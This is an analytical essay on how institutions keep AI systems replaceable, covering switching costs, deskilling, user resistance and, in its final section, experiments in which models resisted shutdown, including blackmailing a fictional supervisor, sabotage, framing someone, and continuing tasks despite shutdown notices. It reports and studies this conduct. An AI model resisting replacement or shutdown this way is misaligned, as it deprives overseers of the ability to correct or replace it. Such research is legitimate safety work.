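# Keeping AI systems replaceable once they control information and resources

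## What makes an AI system replaceable, and why rulers are a useful comparison

In November 2022, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a successor to MiDAS, the automated system that had processed the state's unemployment claims for nearly a decade (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). The new system's unemployment tax component went live in February 2026. In a newsletter to its partners, the agency promised the benefits component for later that year.

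MiDAS is much simpler than the AI models that institutions now use to sort intelligence, approve spending or answer the public, but those institutions can end up in the same position as the agency. The agency wanted to get rid of the system, had the legal power to do so, and had picked a contractor to build another, yet more than three years passed before the first piece of work moved to the new one.

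An AI system is replaceable when the institution that uses it can remove it at a price it can afford, within a known time, and even if some people want to keep it. An agency that would have to spend ten times its annual budget to drop its system cannot drop it. An agency that doesn't know whether the move would take a month or five years has nearly the same problem. The third condition is political because it matters only when someone defends the system. The subject therefore overlaps with both AI governance, which studies the rules and institutions under which people build and use AI, and political science, which has long studied the similar problem of making sure that a president or ruling party leaves when its time is up.

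### Removal and the off switch

The incumbent system is the AI system now doing the job. Removal means ending its use and its access to data, money and other systems, whether or not anything takes over. Replacement is removal followed by another system, or people, doing the same job. Shutdown only stops the software from running. A bank can shut a system down overnight for maintenance without removing it, and it can remove a commercial model that keeps running for other customers. Entrenchment is the growth over time of whatever makes an incumbent harder to remove. One such obstacle is switching cost, the one-off cost of moving to an alternative, including losses during the move.

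Discussions of losing control of AI tend to focus on whether people can still constrain the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that this leaves out what people wanted control for. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. An unemployment agency that switches off its AI system and then cannot pay anyone has lost control in this sense.

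Michigan's changeover gives some idea of the scale of the problem in an ordinary office. To prepare for the tax launch, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency closed its offices and all its public services from a Wednesday afternoon until the following Monday morning. Its notice, *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026), urged workers to certify early to avoid delays in their benefits. The agency had planned this interruption and had a successor system to switch to. If the old system had shut down suddenly with no replacement, the agency would have had the same queue of claimants and no reopening date to give them.

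Wei and Shu (2026) reach a similar conclusion about armed forces in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that a system that stops whenever its model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on unchecked, but is brittle if nothing can take the model's place. They propose that the user should be able to switch models, or work in a reduced mode, while keeping the same policies, audit trail and human authority. The reduced mode is the fallback, in which people or a simpler system do a smaller version of the job while the incumbent is off. Wei and Shu argue from design principles and ran no experiment, so they specify a standard but don't show that anyone has met it.

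### Five parts of a working removal

Removing an AI system starts with a trigger that makes someone decide whether to keep it, such as an accident, a failed test or a better product. These triggers work only if someone notices them and is willing to object. An expiry date is more dependable, because permission to use the system ends on that day unless someone renews it. Constitutions apply the same device to presidents through term limits.

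Replacement also requires a removal authority, a person or body with both the legal power and the practical means to order removal. Institutions often have one without the other. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning, gives the example of an advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control contracts and deployment. Such a panel may raise awareness, but it cannot correct anything. A removal authority can also be captured, meaning that the incumbent or its backers come to control the body that is supposed to judge it.

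The authority then needs evidence it can trust. Suppose the system that refuses benefit claims also keeps the only record of wrongful refusals. A low error count could mean that the system makes few errors or that it fails to record them, and the authority could not tell which. Tran argues more generally that an institution that keeps unfavorable evidence out of its decisions may appear successful only because nobody recorded its problems.

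The fourth part is ownership of the accounts the system pays from, the data it works on, the credentials that open other systems and the logs of what it did. Wei and Shu propose that the user keep control of versions, limits on use and logs even when a commercial supplier provides the model. If the supplier controls them, it can suspend the service, change its price or limit what it offers. They add that the possibility of withdrawal shifts the bargaining even before the supplier acts.

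Finally, there has to be a replacement that works, and institutions can easily believe they have one when they don't. Tran counts a contractual right to terminate and a procurement officer's list of other vendors as weak evidence that leaving is feasible. Better evidence would be a migration that staff have tested, a funded continuity plan, and employees who still know how to do the work. Parallel running and exit plans produce this kind of evidence. Parallel running means operating the incumbent and its possible replacement on the same work and comparing results. An exit plan is a written and tested procedure for leaving a system or supplier.

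If one of the five parts is missing, the others may not be enough to remove an AI system. Tran imagines two hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order an AI system's suspension, but the hospital can't safely carry on without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Both hospitals keep the system they have. Even if each part worked nine times in ten and failures were independent, a removal would succeed only about 59 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a system that holds the records weakens the evidence, and therefore the trigger and the authority too.

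Tested fallbacks, spare expertise and compatible interfaces cost money even in years when nobody needs them, and Tran accepts that an institution cannot eliminate every dependency. A change of supplier also does not prove that an institution's process for judging and replacing systems works, because the institution may switch after a budget cut or a price rise without anyone having judged the old system.

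### What happens when people are no longer needed

The most developed account of why formal powers over AI might stop working concerns whole states. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens as well as they do partly because of explicit controls such as voting and protest. They suspect that an implicit control matters more, which is that states depend on people for taxes, labor, administration and military service, and for policing by officers who could refuse an order. A government that depends on educated workers and motivated troops has its own reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

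AI could gradually remove the state's dependence on its citizens. Once AI systems do much of the work, a growing share of tax revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages. Automated security forces do not refuse orders and have no relatives among the protesters. Each change makes it a little easier for the state to ignore its citizens. Elections and oversight board meetings continue, while politicians turn to AI systems to draft legislation and advise them on existing law. On this account, competition between firms and between states is enough to produce this outcome, without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power, because those who hold back lose ground to those who do not.

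The argument is stronger than the historical evidence for it. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their people. These states can act more independently of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the example but overstates it, wrongly placing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The example is better evidence about political voice than about living standards. Even for political voice, the comparison is limited, because many oil states never depended much on taxpayers, whereas the prediction for AI concerns democracies that now depend on them and would have to stop doing so.

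Still, the mechanism also applies to a single office. An agency can do without its software as long as it has caseworkers who can decide claims by hand. When the last of them retires, the director can no longer remove the system in practice, even though the rules still allow it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "irreversible entanglement" for the point at which people depend on AI too heavily to withdraw it. Organisations that work at the speed of AI need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, shutting the systems down becomes too harmful to be practical, because it would cut off the livelihoods that depend on them. The paper compares this to shutting off a power grid. Armed forces have a further reason to keep their systems, since a force that gave up its automated defences could not match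 a rival that kept them.

Hendrycks and colleagues make this case in a few paragraphs, without measurements, and their comparison with the power grid is more encouraging than they intend. Nobody switches off the whole grid, but operators retire individual power stations without interrupting the electricity supply. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the difficulty of giving up AI altogether. An institution that couldn't do that could still replace one AI system with another, provided a rival exists, the data can be moved, and someone other than the current system can judge the result. Their point about lost skills still holds, because skilled people are the only fallback that does not require a second AI system.

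*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence from disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, briefly answers Kulveit and colleagues that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This answer misses their argument, because Kulveit and colleagues accept that people will keep the vote but doubt that it will have much influence.

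Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a better objection, which is that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios lose work and influence and do almost nothing about it. In the past, people have organised against new technologies. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects outcomes to vary between countries because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

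This weakens the original argument's claim that the slide is smooth and more or less universal, but it does less to weaken the claim that incumbents become hard to remove. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the looms stayed. He allows that events could unfold gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and he offers no systematic way to predict which mechanism will prevail. Two of his mechanisms favour the incumbent. One is lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse because everyone has built around them. The other is a bloc of "AI-loyalists", the employees, contractors and infrastructure firms that depend on the systems for income and would defend them.

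In his railway example, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped the adoption of a single standard. The example shows that entrenched technology can be replaced, but a war helped bring about the change, and an agency needs a procedure it can write into a contract.

### Where the comparison with rulers holds

Control of information and resources gives a ruler who wants to stay in power beyond their mandate a large advantage over any challenger. The government compiles the statistics, and in many countries it appoints the officials who run elections. Salaries, contracts and permits also pass through the state, so people who need them have reason to keep quiet. An AI system that runs an agency's records and payments can gain similar advantages. It produces the figures managers use to judge it, and other departments cannot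 do their work without its output.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and curate the information people see. The paper presents this as a claim about function that does not imply personhood or consciousness. The examples show that AI systems shape outcomes, but they are weaker evidence that the systems hold power of their own, since in each case a firm or agency gave the system its role and could, at least formally, take it back. The functional claim is still enough for questions about removal, because whether a system can be a judge in its own case depends on where the records used to judge it come from, and not on whether it has an inner life.

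The comparison with rulers is useful because politics has many cases to study, while AI has few so far. People who study government have seen leaders face term limits, hostile auditors and budget controls, and have seen which of these failed. They have also learned to look for evasion, in which a leader stays past a limit by using the rules rather than openly breaking them. In an agency that uses AI, the equivalent might be a "temporary" extension of a system's permission, drafted by the team that runs it and renewed every year.

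### Where it fails

Rulers usually want to stay in office because it brings power, money, and sometimes protection from prosecution. An AI system may have no such wish. Whether some models nonetheless act to avoid replacement has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from how rulers behave.

AI systems also differ from rulers in that they can be copied, which can make them harder or easier to replace. After an institution removes a system, copies may remain in backups, in a contractor's product or in a second department that bought the same model. But an institution, unlike an electorate, can run the old and new versions on the same files for a month, compare them, and return to the old one if the new one performs worse.

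An AI system also holds no legal office, so it has no term or mandate to cite as grounds for staying in place. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the court case was between Anthropic and the government. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed that even a ruling in Anthropic's favour would leave the military free to choose another provider. By late September, an appeals court had sided with the government, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

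That case points to the largest difference, which is that an AI system's supplier and users are often the ones who keep it in place. Wei and Shu describe several ways a supplier can gain leverage over an army without formal authority. It can build restrictions into the model, change the model in an update, or withhold the explanation for a refusal. Users also contribute by slowly adjusting their expectations to what the dominant product does. Wei and Shu note that none of this requires bad intent. So when an AI system appears to have captured its overseers, the better guess is usually that a company or department has captured them and is defending the system.

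*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI in a bureaucracy as neither exactly a simple tool nor a moral agent, and bases the legitimacy of its use entirely on human design decisions, from procurement to the assignment of responsibility. This is a useful corrective to describing AI as an actor, which can lead us to overlook the people who signed the contract.

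Human rulers can also benefit from an AI system that is hard to replace. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models what happens when AI-run administration outlives the government that set it up. At first, writing procedures down for the AI improves documentation and deters obvious abuse. Past a certain point, further standardisation makes the procedures easier to exploit, and a new government inherits a working system that it can learn and use for its own purposes. Voters may then remove the politician while the AI system stays in place.

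### Three sources of resistance

An attempt to remove a system may stall because of dependence, meaning that the work would stop or get much worse without the system. This obstacle would remain even if everyone in the organization wanted the system gone. Michigan's long changeover shows that even an agency that wants to switch and already has a contractor moves slowly. Kulveit and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both base their arguments mainly on dependence.

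People who benefit from the system are a different obstacle. They include the supplier with a contract to renew, the manager who staked a career on the system, and the users who like it. They would still object if an equally good replacement were ready at no cost, which is how to recognise them. Jedlička's loyalist bloc is an example. An authority that does not answer to these people might overcome their resistance, which funding fallbacks will not do.

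The third possible obstacle is the system's own conduct. A model might slant its reports, hide a fault or interfere with its successor. This obstacle gets the most attention, and it is the only one that requires testing the model itself, to see whether it behaves differently after learning that it is due to be replaced.

A ruler combines all three obstacles to replacement, because the person who wants to stay also commands the supporters and controls what others depend on. With an AI system, the obstacles can occur separately, and fixing one does little about the others. An agency that suspects its model of sabotage, when it actually lacks a way to export its data, will spend money on the wrong problem. The obstacles can also reinforce each other without anyone intending it. A supplier that profits from a system has little reason to hurry to build the export tool that would let its customer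 leave, and each year of delay adds to the records the customer would have to move.

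## How institutions come to depend on an AI system

When an office brings in an AI system, it can usually drop it within weeks, because the old software still runs, the staff remember how they did the work before, and no other department has built anything that relies on the new system. A few years later, dropping it may take a budget, a project team and a year's notice, even though nobody decided to make the system permanent.

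### How the cost of leaving builds up

An imaginary benefits office uses a language model to sort claims and draft replies. Its staff write prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to handle each kind of case, and improve them by trial and error. If the model tends to overlook dates, someone adds a line about dates. After a year the office has hundreds of these corrections, all fitted to one model's tendencies. Another model has different tendencies, so some of the corrections will be useless and a few may do harm. The office's tests have the same weakness, because the staff wrote them to catch this model's errors.

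The system builds up a history of past conversations and the preferences it has inferred from them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts this history first in a list of things that keep customers with their AI supplier, because it is hard to move between providers. An office with a clear contractual right to its data still has to convert it into a form a successor can use.

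Other software then starts to rely on the model. Taboga's list includes the permissions, credentials and access rules that an AI agent needs before it can act in other systems. In the benefits office, the payments system might wait for the model's output, and the fraud team might use its labels in a weekly report. The fraud team would probably do this without asking anyone, and it wouldn't offer to pay for rewriting the report if the model were replaced.

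Some of these links lie outside the institution. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Claude also reaches the US government through other companies' products, including Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock service. An agency could cancel its own contract with Anthropic and still use Claude inside a product whose model it cannot change. Goodwin and Salem add that nobody can reliably identify code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to remove everything a supplier has produced, but it matters much less for replacing Claude, since programs Claude wrote keep running without it.

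The last two kinds of dependence involve people. Caseworkers who no longer decide claims by hand get out of practice, or they leave and the office doesn't fill their posts. Users come to like the system and object to proposals to remove it.

An AI system that has taken over an institution's clerical work is harder to replace than an elected leader, because removing it also removes some of the capacity that a successor would need. When a leader loses office, the civil service stays and the successor can start governing the next morning, but an AI system in this role is closer to the civil service than to the leader.

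### When a better system is no longer worth the move

Suppose a rival would be worth *g* more than the incumbent each year, in better work or lower bills, and the institution expects to enjoy that gain for *H* years. If the switching cost is *S*, replacement pays only if

*g* × *H* > *S*.

In this invented example, switching to a rival system gains the institution 4 million a year for the five years after the switch, or 20 million in total, whenever it switches. Switching costs 6 million at the start, and the cost rises by 5 million a year as prompts, records and links accumulate.

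| Year of the move | Value of the rival (millions) | Switching cost (millions) | Net result (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 | +9 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | −1 |

In year 3 the rival is still better by the same amount as on the first day, but on these numbers the institution would be right to turn it down. If anyone made a mistake, it was letting three years pass without doing anything about the switching cost. If the office had held the yearly rise in that cost to 2 million, switching would have remained worthwhile until year 7.

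The result depends on how far ahead the manager looks. A manager who looks only three years ahead expects a gain of 12 million and rejects the move as early as year 2. Discounting future gains at 10 per cent a year has a similar effect, cutting the 20 million to about 15 million.

Fast progress in AI can either preserve or weaken the case for replacing a system later. If the rival's lead grows by another 1 million a year, each year of waiting adds 5 million to the value of switching. This exactly offsets the rise in switching cost, so replacement remains worthwhile. But the new system may also be out of date in two years. With a two-year horizon, the original rival is worth only 8 million, and switching is worthwhile only if the institution does it immediately.

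The incumbent's supplier can also calculate that switching would cost its customer 36 million by year 6. The supplier could then raise its price by up to 3.2 million a year, for a worse product, before the customer had a financial reason to leave.

*g* is harder to estimate in practice than it looks in the formula. If the incumbent system wrongly refuses benefits, for example, *g* should include the harm that replacing it would stop, but an office that counts only licence fees and staff hours will leave that harm out.

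### Incumbent suppliers in federal computing

The best evidence on whether government buyers stay with their existing supplier comes from mainframes, the large central computers of the 1970s. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein 1990) compared successive inventories of computers in US federal offices to work out what each office bought between 1972 and 1983. In offices that had only Honeywell machines, 84 per cent of purchases went to Honeywell again. The equivalent figure was 73 per cent for Univac, 60 for Burroughs, 56 for IBM, 54 for DEC and 46 for Control Data.

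Raw loyalty rates don't separate the reasons an office stays with a vendor, one of which may be that it needs the kind of machine that vendor makes. Greenstein therefore built a statistical model that predicted which of the five largest vendors an office would choose, based on what it already owned and on features such as the size of the system it wanted and its branch of government. He ran it on 559 purchases, and on 613 when he included machines from two firms that had left the industry.

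Having a vendor's system on site strongly predicted that an office would buy from that vendor again, but the amount the office had invested in the vendor mostly did not. This doesn't fit the worked example above, in which the switching cost rises every year. Greenstein suggests that the main costs may have been one-off, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. In that case, the switching cost jumps when an institution adopts a system and then levels off, and a better rival may stay worth buying for much longer than three years. An institution could find out whether its AI system follows this pattern or the one in the example by estimating its switching cost every year.

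IBM was the exception. About 90 per cent of its private customers stayed with it, against 56 per cent of the federal offices. Many people in government computing blamed a congressional committee under Jack Brooks, which they believed deliberately delayed orders for IBM machines. Greenstein found that much of the gap arose because many federal offices still had IBM's 1400 series from the early 1960s, which was not very compatible with the later 360 and 370 families. Offices that owned a 360 or 370 returned to IBM about as often as other vendors' customers returned to theirs. IBM appeared to have no incumbent's advantage with offices that owned neither.

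Owners of IBM 1400-series computers had to convert their programs whichever new machine they bought, so staying with IBM saved them little. AI customers are in the same position when a supplier retires a model and offers a successor that behaves differently. They have to rework their prompts and tests anyway, so this is when considering a rival takes the least extra work.

Greenstein acknowledges that his data cannot separate lock-in from satisfaction. An office that bought Honeywell three times in a row may have been stuck, or it may have liked Honeywell. The compatibility result is harder to explain by satisfaction alone, so it is better evidence that switching costs mattered. *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein 1995), a later article based on the agencies' own studies, concluded that late-1970s mainframes had many of the features people associate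 with lock-in.

The buyers also argued about whether to count switching costs when they compared bids. Federal computer users complained that the General Services Administration, which supervised large purchases, ignored the cost of converting software. Cabral and Greenstein (1989) analysed the trade-off in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*. A buyer who ignores the cost will sometimes pay for a move that wasn't worth making, but adding it to every outsider's price shows the incumbent how much it can overcharge. With the invented figures, the incumbent could overcharge by up to 16 million in year 2.

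An agency can also skip competitive bidding. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, includes long experience with an incumbent vendor among the factors that bear on whether agencies invited rival bids or bought from a single supplier without them. If no rival ever bids, the agency has no good estimate of *g* and may never learn that a better system exists.

### Whether people keep the skill

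A customer who wanted to replace a mainframe could at least hire programmers. An institution that wants to replace an AI system that makes judgements needs people who can still make those judgements themselves. The first direct measurements of whether people keep that ability come from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. They compared the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months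 before the tool arrived and the three months after.

That share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Another reason for doubt is that, in the study's second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per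 cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce this pattern, though the doctors' attention may also have slipped so far that the AI only partly made up for it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate changed little, from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 and then 27.2. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after it was withdrawn. That final rate was no different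 from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for the patients they saw.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade when people have to rely on themselves again. If so, an institution that removes its system should expect performance to drop for a few weeks or months and then recover. The evidence for even this is thin. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal. In the Norwegian study, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

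The people in both studies had also learned the job before the AI arrived. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. Neither study covers employees who have never worked without AI or employees who have left, and these cases are more worrying for an institution. A caseworker who is out of practice might need a month of supervised work, but an office that has let its caseworkers go must recruit and train new ones, possibly with nobody left to teach them.

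Goodwin and Salem add that career civil servants not only process work but can also recognise unlawful conduct, resist it and warn the legislature. When an AI system displaces them, the institution loses part of its fallback and some of the people most likely to notice that the system needs replacing.

### Users who want the system kept

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show how some users can resist the removal of a model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu's calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option.

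*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and about 6 per cent did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others were angry mainly that nobody had given them a choice, and Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they help explain why campaigners objected but are weak evidence of how ordinary users felt.

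OpenAI was more careful the next time it retired GPT-4o. According to OpenAI (2026), it used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to give people more control over warmth and tone. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts free users, it probably understates the model's popularity among those who could select it, since OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

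More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), and some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last and of giving too little notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). OpenAI retired the model on schedule, 190 days after first replacing it as the default.

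A small, determined group of users delayed a model's removal by about half a year, even though the company owned the model and could ignore them. They had no vote, and their main leverage was to cancel their subscriptions. A public agency could find it harder to remove a model, because its users may be employees with a union or citizens who can write to their representatives. The comparison with rulers works better here, since these users can defend an incumbent system through the same channels as a politician's supporters.

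Wu, who studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, argues that a technically newer version of a system may not effectively replace the old one for the people who use it. That seems right, and an institution deciding whether to switch should count what its users would lose in the move. But people can also grow attached to a system for reasons that have little to do with how well it does its job. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model has no aim of staying in service. An institution therefore shouldn't take users' enthusiasm as proof that the system works.

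### Are language models easier to swap?

A serious objection to much of this is that language models may be easier to replace than mainframes were. Mainframe customers had to convert their programs because one maker's software did not run on another's machines. Language models take in and return ordinary text, and suppliers offer them through similar interfaces, so a programmer can sometimes send the same request to a different model by changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter runs a marketplace that passes requests to many suppliers. If switching is that easy, *S* is small and grows slowly, and the experience of the 1970s is a poor guide.

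Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, give some support to both sides. Taboga reports a study covering May to September 2025, when closed models, which customers can use only on their makers' terms, handled about 80 per cent of the text on the marketplace. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers bill for. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' performance. Taboga describes the closed models as around six times as expensive, though these prices imply about eight.

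Taboga takes the premium as a sign that customers will pay to avoid the cost and trouble of moving. Some of the premium surely reflects this, but buyers were also paying for reliability, for a supplier they could hold to a contract, and for the 10 per cent of performance that the alternatives lacked, which may be the part they needed. The premium therefore does not measure switching costs.

By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories carried only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 62 per cent in January. Taboga also mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. These shifts make the objection look much stronger, at least for companies with large bills and good engineers.

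But the same closed models' traffic nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while total traffic grew almost eightfold. Their share fell because most of the new traffic went to other models. A new project has no old prompts or records to move, so it can start with any model. The figures are compatible with new work going to the cheapest adequate model while much of the old work stays where it is. An agency with ten years of case files has mostly old work, so it may be less likely to switch.

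Similar interfaces also make only the connection to a new model easy. The office still has to retune its prompts and rebuild its tests, and measured migrations between models can show how much work this takes. It also has to move the stored history and get security approval for the new model's access to other systems. If the model is built into another company's product, the office may be unable to switch models at all. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organisations whose workflows rely on an older model, which suggests that switching takes effort even between models from the same supplier.

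Users can also remain attached to an AI system when replacing it is technically easy. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5 within the same app, which required almost no technical work from them, but thousands still protested.

Being able to switch between AI models doesn't make up for lost staff skills. An office with five interchangeable suppliers and no caseworkers can't decide claims if a court or a security flaw forces it to stop using all five.

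## How AI models behave when they are due to be replaced

Lost skills, old records and loyal users can keep an AI system in place even if the system does nothing to defend itself. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models act to stay in service. Some models did so in most trials, but the rates often fell sharply when the researchers reworded the instructions. People who have studied the results disagree about what they mean.

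### Why a system with a goal might resist

An AI system can have a reason to avoid replacement without fearing death. If its goal is to shorten a hospital's waiting list, it can probably shorten the list further if it is still in use next month. Staying in use would help with most other goals too, so systems built for very different purposes could all resist removal. This is known as the instrumental argument.

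Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved theorems that make the argument more precise. In simplified form, suppose that people will shut an agent down with probability *g* if it leaves the off button alone, and with a smaller probability *f* if it interferes. Judged by the agent's own goal, carrying on is worth *U* and shutdown is worth *P*. Interfering then improves the expected outcome by

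(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*).

The result is positive whenever *U* is even slightly larger than *P*. An agent that gives no weight to whether it has tampered with the button will therefore tamper with it, unless it would lose more by doing so than it would gain.

The formula is less alarming for replacement than for shutdown. If a successor will pursue the same goal equally well, *P* is about equal to *U*, and the incumbent gains nothing by resisting. If the successor will pursue it better, the incumbent should favor being replaced. On this argument, resistance is likely mainly when the institution has changed its goals or when replacement would lose the incumbent's unfinished work.

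Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to shut down changes the calculation. People who ask an agent to stop have probably noticed something wrong, so an agent that cares what they want should lower its estimate of *U*. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. The objection applies only to agents that care what people want, and developers can't yet be sure that theirs do. Thorstad is also asking whether AI would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and doesn't dispute that some systems will resist in milder situations. Resistance in those situations is already a problem for an agency that only wants to change systems.

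Training can make a model more or less likely to resist being replaced. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and a model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a shutdown as one of them. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). That finding came from questionnaires, and a model's answers may not predict what it does.

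Self-preservation is also easy to train into a model on purpose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to show it with examples one exchange long, then testing them in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown and replacement. In one, the model worked as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It argued for its own continuation clearly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

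### Blackmail and maths problems

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from across the industry. In the version that drew attention, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

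Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later ran Claude Sonnet 4 through three tests of this kind, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. In a blackmail run they quote, the model's reasoning closely follows the instrumental argument. The prompt had given it the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so.

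*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, a safety organisation, ran a simpler test more than 100,000 times across 13 models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown ahead of everything else.

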